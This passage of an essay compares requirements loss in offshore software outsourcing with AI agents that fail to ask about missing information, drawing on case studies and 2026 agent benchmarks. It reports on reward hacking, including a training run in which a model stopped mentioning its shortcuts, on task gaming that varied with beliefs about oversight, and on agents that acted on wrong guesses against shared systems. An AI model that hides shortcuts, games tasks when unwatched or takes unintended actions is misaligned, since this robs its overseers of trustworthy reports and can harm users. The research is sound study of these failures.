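Dibbern and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They studied a large German financial services company that had sent software work to Indian vendors. With help from two of the company's senior managers, they chose three development projects and three maintenance projects, all of similar size and started at about the same time. They deliberately included some projects that seemed to have gone well and some that did not.

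The researchers held 27 interviews, most of them about two hours long, with project managers, team members and business staff at the client and with people at the vendors. They were looking for the client's extra costs, meaning the time, effort and resources it spent beyond its payments to the vendor. They counted four types:

- *Specification and design*: defining what the software must do, and sometimes how to build it.
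- *Knowledge transfer*: teaching the vendor's staff about the client's business and systems.
- *Control*: checking that the vendor was doing what the client wanted.
- *Coordination*: fitting the work of the two sides together.

The company had kept no proper record of these extra costs. One business manager had worked days of more than 14 hours that were never accounted for, and a project manager said that nobody had looked at the original business case again. The researchers therefore rated each project's extra costs from what interviewees said. As a check, they counted the remarks about costs per client interviewee, which ranked the projects in a broadly similar order. The project managers also agreed with the ratings when they saw them.

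| Project | Work | Client-specific knowledge needed | Client's extra costs | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend | Rebuild part of the current-account system | High | High | Fixed price |
| Corporatepay | Build a billing system for corporate customers | High | High | Fixed price |
| Interchange | Maintain a payment platform | Medium to high | Medium to high | Fixed price |
| Subsidpay | Maintain a heavily customised payment package | Medium | Medium to high | Fixed price |
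| Corpaccess | Maintain corporate customers' access to electronic payments | Medium | Low | Time and materials |
| Webport | Build a financial web portal | Low to medium | Low to medium | Fixed price |

Costs rose with the amount of client-specific knowledge the work needed, and Frontend needed the most. It replaced systems that the company had built for itself over almost 30 years, which contained business rules that "even the business unit itself was not aware of anymore". The vendor had expected to learn the rules by analysing the old program with its own tools, but that did not work. Under the business case, the vendor was to do 60 per cent of the work, but the client ended up doing 70 per cent, and some of its staff flew to India to help with testing.

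Webport was the project that needed the least domain knowledge. A vendor employee called it purely technical, and developers could display exchange rates without knowing how they were calculated.

Corpaccess cost less than its medium rating would suggest. The vendor's project manager and one colleague had already worked on a related project for the same client, so they knew its systems. Frontend's vendor had also worked for the client before, but on very different projects, and Frontend's costs were still high.

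### Effort without understanding

Dibbern and colleagues found little sign that the extra spending on control went mainly on catching vendors exploiting their client, as it should have if they had been doing so. The client's staff described the vendors' people as highly motivated and willing to learn, even on Frontend and Corporatepay, where transaction cost economics predicts the worst behaviour. The software still fell short because the developers did not understand the requirements or the business behind them, and the client spent far more time than planned looking for errors. On Frontend, the client's staff built their own technical implementation to judge whether the vendor's was right.

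Corporatepay shows how a client can end up supervising a vendor closely without distrusting it. The vendor was responsible for the functional specification, and the client found many gaps in it. The client then took back every task except the programming, which stayed in India. The project manager needed three more people to coordinate the work and said this could easily add €600,000 to the cost.

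The exception was staffing, where clients complained that many of the vendors' people had come straight from university and that others left soon after learning the job. Dibbern and colleagues count this as a form of opportunism, because a vendor should have told the client about its staffing before they signed a contract. One vendor said openly that experts from a central group started a project, trained a local team, and then moved on. Another encouraged its staff to change projects to gain experience. On Interchange, the project manager responded by going through the CVs of almost every proposed team member.

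When vendor staff left, the client had to pay for explaining the same things again to their replacements. A business manager on Corporatepay said that a key person had gained valuable knowledge and then "was gone for good". But Frontend was one of the two most expensive projects even though its vendor lost only 7 to 8 per cent of its staff, compared with an Indian average that the vendor put at about 30 per cent. Low turnover was evidently not enough to keep costs down when the work was this hard to understand.

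The 100-project study also found that the contract affected staffing, so two quite different kinds of evidence support this part of the incentive argument, though they do not match neatly. All five of the German company's fixed-price projects had quality problems, and its one time-and-materials project did not. Dibbern and colleagues credit that project's success to experienced staff. With only one such project in the sample, nobody can tell how much the contract contributed.

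The developers' silence is harder to classify. On Webport, the client's business unit drew up a storyboard because the developers "didn't ask questions", and the few they did ask showed that they had not understood how the web page worked. Client staff attributed such silence to Indian working culture, saying that people respected hierarchy and found it hard to admit confusion, but an employee of one vendor said culture was never a problem. Someone who hides confusion out of politeness withholds information from the client, as an opportunist would, but gains nothing by it.

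As a remedy, Frontend's manager made people explain back what they had been told, and the misunderstandings came out only then. A developer who understood the rule but was keeping a doubt quiet could have explained it correctly. These developers explained it wrongly, which suggests that they did not know what they had missed. Contract terms that punish silence would have done little to help them. Formal qualifications also did little. Webport's manager was astonished to be tracking the plan and status of a vendor that held the highest maturity rating.

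Six projects at one company are a small basis for a general claim. The same researchers also rated both the knowledge a project needed and its costs, largely from the same interviews, so their impression of one may have influenced their rating of the other. The vendors' employees were more guarded than the client's, and a vendor that was cheating undetected would not have told the researchers. The finding is still hard to reconcile with the incentive view, because the researchers included opportunism in their theory from the start, looked for it, and found it mainly in one place.

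### Rewards in a model's training

An AI agent's training gives it something comparable to incentives, although the agent collects no fee for a change request and has no better-paying client to move to. Its developer scored its outputs and adjusted the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If confident, finished jobs scored higher than honest questions, the model will tend to deliver such jobs instead of asking.

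*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about false statements. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of guessing correctly, a guess scores *p* points on average, so guessing is better than admitting uncertainty whenever *p* is above zero. If a wrong answer instead lost a point, a guess would average *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, and would be better only when the model was more likely right than wrong.

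The same arithmetic applies to the billing system if a developer trains an agent on tasks with hidden tests. An agent that guesses the meaning of the ambiguous deadline has perhaps an even chance of passing, while an agent that stops to ask is certain to fail if the tests run on whatever code exists at that point. Training on many such tasks would favour guessing. This extends the argument of Kalai and colleagues, who had mainly question-and-answer tests in mind. The extension would not hold if the training tasks let the agent ask and get an answer.

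Kalai and colleagues describe both causes. A model first makes errors because it lacks the knowledge to distinguish some false statements from true ones. The errors then persist because the scoring rewards guesses. They want to fix the second cause by changing how established benchmarks award points, and think adding separate tests for false statements would achieve less.

Human raters can have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that developers often train models on people's ratings of answers and that raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one. A client can have the same effect on a vendor by praising the team whose status reports never contain a problem.

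Google has published a case in which training changed what a model disclosed. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that penalised reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. By accident, the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not feed into any released model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

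Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. So penalising the reasoning probably made the model stop mentioning them, and Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A manager who reprimanded developers for putting doubts in writing could expect much the same result.

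The case is about shortcuts, and an agent that assumes calendar days has not necessarily taken one. It also concerns the model's reasoning, not the closing message that the head of accounts would read. It does show that training can reduce disclosure without reducing the behaviour that should be disclosed.

The effect of training probably varies a great deal between models. The AI security company Gray Swan tested 20 models for reward hacking on everyday tasks. According to *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash did it in 62.8 per cent of trials and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8 per cent. Missing information is unlikely to explain such a large gap between models on the same test. The head of accounts' choice of model may therefore matter as much as a vendor's contract would have, especially since she cannot retrain a model the way she can renegotiate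 a contract.

### Telling ignorance from a bad incentive

Checking whether the software comes out right once the missing rule is supplied does not separate the two causes. Given the rule, a developer who had never heard of disputed invoices would handle them correctly, and so would one who had wondered about them but kept quiet.

A better test keeps the information the same and changes only what the receiver gains or loses by speaking up. Suppose the wholesaler gave two similar teams the same incomplete specification and paid one for every real gap it reported before coding. If the paid team asked about disputed invoices and the other did not, incentives were at least part of the cause. If neither team asked, both had probably missed the problem, and the wholesaler should spend its money on explaining the business. The test is imperfect because payment would also make people search harder,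 so some of the extra questions would be about gaps they had not noticed before.

No offshore study described here ran such a trial. It is easy to run with AI agents, because a researcher can give the same model the same task hundreds of times and change one sentence about the consequences. *why do models task game* ran a similar trial on task gaming, a broad term for appearing to complete a task without doing what the user intended. Whether the model DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's capability, and whether it would get points for partial success. A model that simply did not know how to do the task would have had no reason to respond to those beliefs. Google's comparison follows the same logic, because the main difference between its two runs was whether the penalty could affect the model's reasoning.

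A researcher could apply the test to requirements loss by leaving the dispute rule out of the billing request and, in half the runs, telling the agent that a reviewer will give full credit for an unresolved question. Comparing how often the agent raises disputed invoices with and without that sentence would indicate how much of its silence comes from reward.

The experiment is still needed because the agent's reasoning may not show its doubts. If the reasoning includes "unclear whether disputed invoices count" and the final message omits it, the agent had the doubt and did not pass it on. If the reasoning contains no doubt, the head of accounts can conclude much less, because a model whose training penalised such remarks might have left the doubt out of its reasoning too.

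## Do developers and agents ask when something is missing?

Calls, visits and restating requirements help with a missing requirement only if the receiver notices the gap and speaks up. A developer may never wonder what should happen to a disputed invoice, or may wonder and still decide not to call the accounts department. Researchers have studied why offshore developers keep quiet, and several experiments from 2026 measure how often AI agents ask.

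### Status in offshore teams

Levina and Vaast (2008), in *Innovating or Doing as Told?*, studied a large financial services firm that sent complex software work abroad, particularly to India and Russia. Some of the work went to centres the firm owned and some to outside vendors, so the researchers could look separately at the effects of working for different companies and of working in different countries.

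Differences between countries caused more trouble than differences between companies, because the firm treated its own centres and its vendors in much the same way. People in the firm's home country controlled more of the resources, which gave them higher status. That status discouraged offshore staff from contributing as equals.

A developer who asks about a missing requirement, such as how to handle disputed invoices, implies that the specification is incomplete. The person who wrote it may also decide who stays on the project, so it is safer for the developer to build what the document says.

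Levina and Vaast found that some managers in the home country reduced these status differences by using their own position and resources. On the billing project, the developer could not have arranged direct contact with the head of accounts himself, but such a manager might connect them and make clear to her that his questions deserved her time.

This was a qualitative study of one firm, and it did not measure how many questions went unasked. Managers who made this effort may also have run their projects better in other ways.

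### Culture, contracts and rank

Clients often attribute such silence to national culture, as client staff on the Webport project did when the vendor's developers asked few questions. Winkler, Dibbern and Heinzl, who studied Webport, published *The impact of cultural differences in offshore outsourcing* in 2008, also about German companies' projects in India. They concluded that power distance (how far people accept that power is unequal) and a more passive attitude to work affected the relationship between client and vendor.

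*Managing Cross-Cultural Issues in Global Software Outsourcing* (Krishna, Sahay and Walsham, 2004) reports a British manager's account of his Indian supplier's programmers, who would not voice criticism in meetings, out of deference to authority, but sometimes emailed their opinions afterwards. The programmers had noticed problems and were willing to report them, but not to contradict a senior person in front of others. A client who relied on meetings would have wrongly concluded that they had no doubts.

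Employees outside India also defer to their bosses. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports interviews with 40 employees in the United States, 85 per cent of whom had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Their most common reason was fear that people would think badly of them.

Culture also cannot easily explain why the same people ask questions on one project and keep quiet on the next. Vidolov and Kelly studied developers in Jaipur who communicated far less with their Irish client on the second project than on the first, after the client's contact person had changed and the companies had begun to quarrel about money.

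That quarrel suggests that commercial interests matter too, since a vendor that admits confusion during a dispute gives the client an argument against paying. But a contract cannot be the whole explanation, because Levina and Vaast found the same status problem in centres the firm owned.

Rank seems to explain more of the silence than culture does on its own, but these studies cannot fully separate the two because the offshore team usually works in the poorer country, earns less and depends on the client for its next job. Separating them would require observing the same developers working for clients of higher and lower standing, which none of these studies did.

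### Agents with part of the task missing

An AI agent has no job to lose, so its failure to ask about missing information needs another explanation. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when different parts of a task are ambiguous or missing. It adapted 48 practical tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, setting file permissions or producing a sales report. Each task had a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Context means the information needed to do the work, such as which data source to trust, and constraints are limits on what the agent may do, such as a ban on opening certain files.

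The researchers ran every version with five models, each in four harnesses, and repeated each combination three times, for 20,160 runs in all. They counted a run as completed if the agent did the work, and as successful if it also kept within the constraints of the complete version. With full information, agents completed 77.0 per cent of runs and succeeded in 76.5 per cent. The results for the incomplete versions were as follows:

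| What the researchers changed | Completed | Successful | Agent asked for information or permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

When the request left out the rules, agents finished as much work as they did with full information, but they kept to the rules in only 4.7 per cent of runs and did not finish the work in any of those. These breaches are requirements loss, not disobedience, because nobody had told the agents the rules. When the request included the rules, agents kept to them in 98.7 per cent of runs.

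The zero is also partly due to how Huang and colleagues wrote the incomplete versions. The complete version of the scheduling task told the agent not to open protected profiles or validation packets, and described the packet as privileged material that the task did not need. The version with missing constraints dropped the ban, told the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and described the packet only as the complete one for this task. A conscientious employee would probably have opened it too. So the result does not mean that agents break every unstated rule in ordinary work, where they may have no reason to do what a rule forbids.

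It does show how little a delegator can learn from a job being completed. If an agent builds the invoice reminders without information about disputes, the head of accounts gets working software and a message that the job is done. If the goal had been missing instead, she would at least have seen that something was wrong, because in those cases the work usually stayed unfinished.

### When agents asked

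Agents asked most often when the goal was missing, but they still did so in fewer than a third of those runs. One request without a goal included an input file's name and a list of prohibited actions, but no instructions for what to do with the file. In the file-permissions task, one agent handled the missing information well. It looked at the available tools and the policy, changed nothing, and asked for "the desired permission configuration and required final action".

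Many others stopped without asking. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at one combination, the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. When the goal was missing, 112 of its runs ended with the work unfinished and no rule broken. In 57 of those runs, the agent had not asked for information.

The low rate for missing constraints is easier to understand. A missing constraint is harder to notice than a missing goal because the request can still look complete. For example, nothing in "Send a reminder when an invoice is overdue" suggests a rule about disputes. Agents asked almost as rarely when the constraints were ambiguous, even though the wording then gave them something to question. In the scheduling task, however, the ambiguous version told the agent to decide for itself whether it needed the profile, so it had little reason to ask.

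How often an agent asked also depended heavily on its harness. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, the rate was 26.6 per cent in NullClaw, 10.7 per cent in Codex, 9.5 per cent in NanoBot and 8.5 per cent in OpenClaw. The difference was largest for DS-Pro, one of the two DeepSeek models, which asked in 47.3 per cent of runs in NullClaw and 3.0 per cent in OpenClaw. GPT-Sol, one of the two OpenAI models, asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4 per cent) than in NullClaw (10.5 per cent).

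Agents in NullClaw asked questions more often than the average for the other three harnesses, by about 6 percentage points when no information was missing and by 17 points when some was. Some of their questions therefore had nothing to do with missing information. Without NullClaw, the harnesses differed less from one another than the models did. The experiment does not identify which feature of NullClaw led agents to ask more.

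These rates count any request for information or permission that the task needed, whether or not it concerned what the researchers had removed. Nobody replied to the requests, so an agent that asked and waited could not finish. The low completion rates for missing goals therefore include some runs in which the agent acted sensibly.

### Agents told to ask

Agents ask much more when instructed to. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eleven coding agents short programming problems with the goal or a constraint removed, or with a precise term replaced by a vague one. They told the agents to ask about anything unclear and not to guess.

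The questions in the agents' first replies covered 77 to 87 per cent of the main points that human experts thought needed clarifying, and 54 to 66 per cent of the missing technical details. When one task said to "organize" a list by its id numbers, GPT-5-Coder asked whether this meant sorting, and in which direction. CodeLlama-70B, a much older model, sorted the list in ascending order without asking.

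Li and colleagues describe three ways agents failed to get the information they needed. Some silently assumed the likeliest meaning, some asked a question too general to answer usefully, such as whether there was anything else, and some invented a constraint of their own. Counting questions can therefore make an agent look diligent even when its questions are too vague to get any information.

The instruction may not be the only cause of the difference between these results and AM-Bench's, because the models and tasks also differed. Li and colleagues' problems were much easier to inspect because the whole task fitted in a short description, so the agent could find the gap by reading closely. An agent working in a company's files may not come across a gap until it is halfway through the task.

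### Gaps that appear during the work

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built tasks with gaps of that kind for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They hid three to five pieces of information in each of 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. One database task was to find the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Agents could use a tool to question a simulated person, who answered only questions about the hidden information.

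The four models, all from early 2026 and since superseded, differed widely in how many gaps they asked about:

| Model | Gaps asked about, database tasks | Gaps asked about, software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 34.6% |

When given all the information, every model solved at least 86 per cent of the database tasks and 67 per cent of the software tasks within three attempts. When the models had to find the gaps and ask about them, the best results were 39.3 per cent on the database tasks and 9.4 per cent on the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that prevented a correct result and that agents could not fill by searching or guessing, so an agent that missed one failed the task. Ordinary work probably has more gaps that a sensible guess can fill.

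The agents needed to explore their working environment before they could ask good questions. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of a database task without access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 per cent. Clients who sign an offshore specification more or less assume that all the questions come before work starts. This is a problem with an agent, because at that stage it would not yet have seen, for example, that some invoices have the status "disputed".

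Depending on the model, only 26 to 57 per cent of the questions concerned a real gap, and the rest got no useful answer. A busy head of accounts might soon stop replying to an agent that asked so many wrong questions.

### Assumptions in place of questions

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests where a wrong guess could do damage. The study used 2,208 versions of 69 routine jobs on software systems, such as deleting old files or undoing a release. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its target, and how much harm a mistake could cause. A vague version might refer only to "the old one" when several things fitted that description.

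Agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the user intended in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model. They changed the wrong thing mainly because the request described the target vaguely. They were almost as likely to act when the request involved a shared or live system, where a mistake would affect other people and be impossible to undo. A sensible developer who would guess about a test file might well ask before deleting a customer database.

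The researchers had turned off the approval prompts for each action, so the agent's judgement was the only safeguard. Turning them on might help less than it seems. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of such prompts. The prompts also come from the harness and let the user approve or reject a command, but they don't establish which of three databases the user meant.

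An agent can also state its assumption instead of asking. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and tested three research agents, which search for sources and write reports. The study sorted the agents' behaviour into three groups: asking the user, stating an assumption and carrying on, or carrying on with no sign of having noticed the gap. The figures below are for the vaguest questions, and each range covers three sets of questions.

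| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

One original question was about treating bleeding after a tonsil operation with the drug tranexamic acid, inhaled as a mist. When the question no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs. Across the study, the share of citations that supported the agents' claims did not fall significantly, so a user could check the sources and still not notice that the report answered a different question.

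The third group may be too large, because a question about tranexamic acid and bleeding in general makes sense on its own, and an agent has no particular reason to suspect that the user was asking about tonsils. Wen and colleagues also relied on what the agents wrote in their reasoning and reports, which may leave out some of their doubts.

In three of four comparisons, report quality fell more when the agent stated an assumption than when it showed no awareness of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents noticed mainly the worst gaps, where any assumption was likely to be wrong. Stating an assumption should still help the user spot a mistake.

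### Whether people and agents are silent for the same reason

Developers and agents both fail to ask partly because they often see nothing to ask about. The vendor's developers on the Frontend project in Germany explained requirements back incorrectly without realising it, and agents in AM-Bench had little reason to suspect a constraint that nobody had mentioned. Both lacked the knowledge that would have revealed the gap. Encouraging questions does little to fix this, so the delegator has to look for the unstated rules.

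When offshore developers and agents could ask a question but don't, the causes differ. Developers consider how asking might affect their standing with the client, and a manager can help by making it safer to speak up. None of the experiments suggests that agents do this. DS-Pro asked far more often about the same tasks in NullClaw than in OpenClaw, so an inability to see gaps cannot be the only reason it didn't ask in OpenClaw. Something in the harness changed its behaviour, and a user can change the harness or add an instruction to ask far more easily than a client can change a developer's position.

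Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding it for asking about real gaps without asking too many irrelevant questions. It became better at asking and completed more tasks, and training on one kind of task also improved its results on the other. This fits the argument that models guess because their training rewarded guessing, but does not prove it. The researchers think the model learned to recognise when it could not resolve a gap by itself, which would mean that it had guessed partly because it lacked that skill.

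Trinh and colleagues also found agents that recognised their uncertainty and still gave a wrong answer. This looks much like the programmer who keeps a doubt to himself in a meeting. But the programmer may email the client about it that evening, whereas nobody learns of the agent's doubt unless they read the log of its reasoning.

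## How much do questions and counter-proposals recover?

A receiver who notices a gap can ask the client about it. The receiver can also say what it plans to build and let the client object. Engineers at one large company turned the second approach into a formal method long before AI agents existed. More recent experiments with agents measure how much of the loss can be recovered by an exchange before building starts.

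### Answering a requirement with a proposal

*Handshaking between Software Projects and Stakeholders Using Implementation Proposals* (Fricker, Gorschek and Myllyperkiö, 2007) describes a method developed with ABB, an industrial engineering company, and tried on a globally distributed project with about 50 engineers. One product manager there said that agreeing on requirements with the software architects had rarely been a problem, but that nobody saw what kind of software the requirements would lead to until it was difficult to change.

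The method works as follows:

1. The client hands over its requirements, which may be incomplete.
2. The developer works out a design and answers the requirements with implementation proposals. Each one describes what the developer intends to build, its advantages and limitations, the assumptions behind the developer's reading of the requirement, the reasons for the design, and any open questions.
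3. The client compares the proposals with what it meant, and corrects the requirements or asks for a different design.
4. The two sides repeat this until they have settled the open questions. They treat a requirement as understood once the client has accepted at least one proposal that covers it.

Designing also forces a developer to make decisions the client did not foresee. The developer can propose a choice without a requirement to work from, and the client's reaction supplies the requirement.

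Suppose the vendor's developer receives the sentence "send a reminder when an invoice is overdue", looks at the billing system, and replies with a proposal.

| Part of the proposal | What the developer writes | What the head of accounts replies |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Every morning, email each customer with an invoice unpaid ten days after its due date. | Ten working days. |
| Assumption | An invoice is unpaid until someone matches a payment to it. | Customers often leave out the invoice number. Check the list of unmatched payments first. |
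| Limitation | A customer who is £1 short will get a reminder. | Ignore the difference if it is a bank fee. |
| Open question | Some invoices have the status "disputed". Do these get reminders? | No. |

The developer can write down the assumption about matched payments without knowing about the clerk's list. The head of accounts had never thought of the list as a rule about reminders, but she can see that the assumption is wrong. The arrangement with the largest customer, which pays on the last Friday of the month, would probably not come up because nothing in the proposal relates to it. Fricker and colleagues accept that the method does not ensure requirements match what people really need.

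Members of the ABB project estimated that the method would save between ten and fifty times what it cost, because it had exposed problems early. But they had so far agreed only on the requirements and the project plan, so they were guessing at the cost of the problems they had avoided. Two of the paper's three authors worked for ABB.

### One product manager and one student

Fricker and Glinz (2010), in *Comparison of Requirements Hand-Off, Analysis, and Negotiation*, measured what each step of such an exchange added. A product manager with more than 20 years' experience had spent about a month, spread over half a year, preparing 51 requirements for a system to manage software licences. An experienced requirements engineer had made sure the specification was good. The architect was a student with six months' software engineering experience.

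The product manager first went through the requirements with the architect in a one-hour meeting. The architect then spent 64 hours designing the system and wrote four implementation proposals, which the two of them discussed for two hours. After each step, the architect rated his ability to develop a product the manager would accept, with 60 per cent meaning just good enough. The researchers also calculated coverage, the share of the requirements for product features that the architect had used to justify some part of his design.

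| Step | Architect's time | Architect's rating of his ability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 1 hour | 20% | 0% |
| Analysis and design | 64 hours | 55% | 31% |
| Negotiation | 2 hours | 65% | 76% |
| Writing up the agreement | 4 hours | 70% | 76% |

The negotiation also added 35 requirements to the original 51, without changing or deleting any of those. The manager was experienced and had taken his time, which suggests that even a careful client can't finish a specification alone. Inviting questions at the handoff would not have achieved the same result. The architect asked only two questions in that meeting, and said afterwards that he could have been more active if he had known the field.

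The jump in coverage overstates how much the meeting recovered. The two men wrote the new requirements while discussing the design, so many were bound to fit it, and the meeting linked only 14 more of the original 51 requirements to the design. It is also unclear how many of the 35 count as recovered losses, since the manager may have meant some of them all along and thought of others only when he saw the proposals.

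The study followed a single pair through the steps in a fixed order. No second pair spent the same two hours on ordinary questions, so the benefit of the proposals themselves is unknown. Nobody built the system during the study to see if the manager would accept it. Fricker had also helped to invent the method. Fricker and Glinz chose an inexperienced architect partly so that he could not easily talk the manager into a design, and they expect proposals from an experienced architect to change the requirements more. The manager later negotiated with two experienced teams, and this time he modified and deleted requirements as well as adding them.

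### Plans written by agents

The most time-consuming part of this method was the 64 hours of design work before the meeting. An agent can draft a design in minutes, and some developers already ask for one. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a developer who tells the agent to write only a plan, then reviews it before the agent "does a ton of work" on a vague request.

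*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes a similar approach for spreadsheets. Its tool, PISTA, begins by showing the actions it plans to take and an editable list of decisions, such as how to handle missing values. It does this because people in the underlying research had trouble stating their requirements and noticed the agent's unstated decisions only after it had carried them out.

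A list of decisions would suit the head of accounts better than an ordinary coding plan, which may say little about the business. Zhou and colleagues found that agents are better at locating the code to change than at working out which constraints to respect. If a plan names the right files but doesn't mention part-paid invoices, it gives her no decision about them to correct.

### A hundred freelance jobs

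*SWE-Clar* measures what such an exchange recovers when an agent then has to build the software. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and the client on each job had paid at least $4,000 in total. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to identify the important requirements in each client's first request and later conversation with the freelancer. Two reviewers with industry experience cross-checked the tasks.

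The agent under test received an incomplete request and a folder of starting materials. It was instructed to ask about anything that affected the work and to suggest options where useful. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, played the client and had the complete requirements. The agent could ask any number of questions, but once it ended the conversation, it had to build the software without further help. The researchers chose this order because real clients may not be available throughout a long project.

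An agent passed a task only if its software passed every acceptance test. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, with 67 per cent of tasks, and GLM-5.3 Flash did worst, with 39 per cent. To find out how much the conversation had contributed, the researchers also ran two of the models with no client at all and with the complete requirements from the start. Here are the results for whole tasks and for individual requirements:

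| Model and measure | No contact with the client | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |

Complete requirements raised GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate by 69 percentage points, and asking questions raised it by 43. Questions therefore recovered 62 per cent of the loss from missing information, leaving a shortfall of 26 points (95 per cent confidence interval 14 to 37). GLM-5.3 Flash recovered 52 per cent of its loss. These estimates are rough because there were only 100 tasks.

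The same calculation for individual requirements gives a recovery of 81 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 76 per cent for GLM-5.3 Flash. These figures are higher than those for whole tasks because a single missed requirement fails a whole task. A client who can easily find and fix one mistake may care more about the figures for individual requirements. But if the missing rule is about disputed invoices, the head of accounts may not find out until a customer complains.

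Both of these models are cheap and scored well below the best. The researchers did not run GPT-6 Astra without a client or with complete requirements, so its 67 per cent does not measure how much its questions recovered.

### What the questions missed

When the agents chose to stop asking questions, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34 to 54 per cent of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The agents still met many of the others because they could combine a partial answer with what they found in the files.

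The agents still got some requirements wrong after the client had disclosed them. To check this, the researchers gave a separate copy of each agent the same conversation and asked it to explain the requirements. The copies contradicted or could not explain 2.8 to 6.4 per cent of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed, and they left out something important in another 2.4 to 14.9 per cent.

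An agent could also explain a requirement correctly and then fail to build it. This happened with 6.1 to 7.8 per cent of all 512 requirements, depending on the model. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna explained that the software should accept an empty history but report an error if the data had the wrong form. Its program first converted every input into a list, so an empty input of the wrong form became an acceptable empty list and produced no error.

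More questions would not have prevented that mistake. Even with complete requirements, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 25 per cent of the tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash 29 per cent. Better questions could still help a good deal, because incomplete disclosure was much more common than misunderstanding.

### A client who already knows the answers

These results depend on conditions that may not hold for an ordinary user. The agents were instructed to ask questions, and agents often don't ask without that instruction. The client was also instructed to confirm or correct any proposal the agent made, so the scores reflect both questions and counter-proposals.

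The simulated client was given every requirement at the start, whereas real clients often don't know all of theirs. The researchers compiled these requirements from whole conversations, using the final version of any that a client had changed. In the original conversations, about 69 per cent of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the period. The rest came up later, and the clients may not have worked some of them out until then. An agent could get such a requirement from the simulated client on the first day, when the real client might not have had an answer.

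The client's answers were also unusually reliable. A reviewer, which also ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, checked each reply before the agent saw it and sent the replies to 561 of 4,418 questions back for revision. Nearly half of those 561 went from wrong to right. The head of accounts has no reviewer, and if she says "unpaid" when she means "unpaid apart from bank fees", the agent will probably accept her answer.

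The simulated client had instructions not to volunteer unrelated requirements. If an agent asked for everything at once, the client had to ask which part the agent wanted to discuss. A talkative human client might be more helpful, for example by mentioning the eleven branches while answering a question about something else.

Studies that compare simulated users with real people give some idea of the possible error, though they used customer-service tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulators cooperated too readily and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that testing with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated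 it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user shifted success rates by up to 9 percentage points.

These studies do not show whether *SWE-Clar*'s figures are too high or too low, and my own reading is too informal a basis for adjusting them. The figures apply to a client who is available, patient and certain of what it wants. Questions should recover less when the client has yet to decide, unless they help it decide.

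### Which questions help

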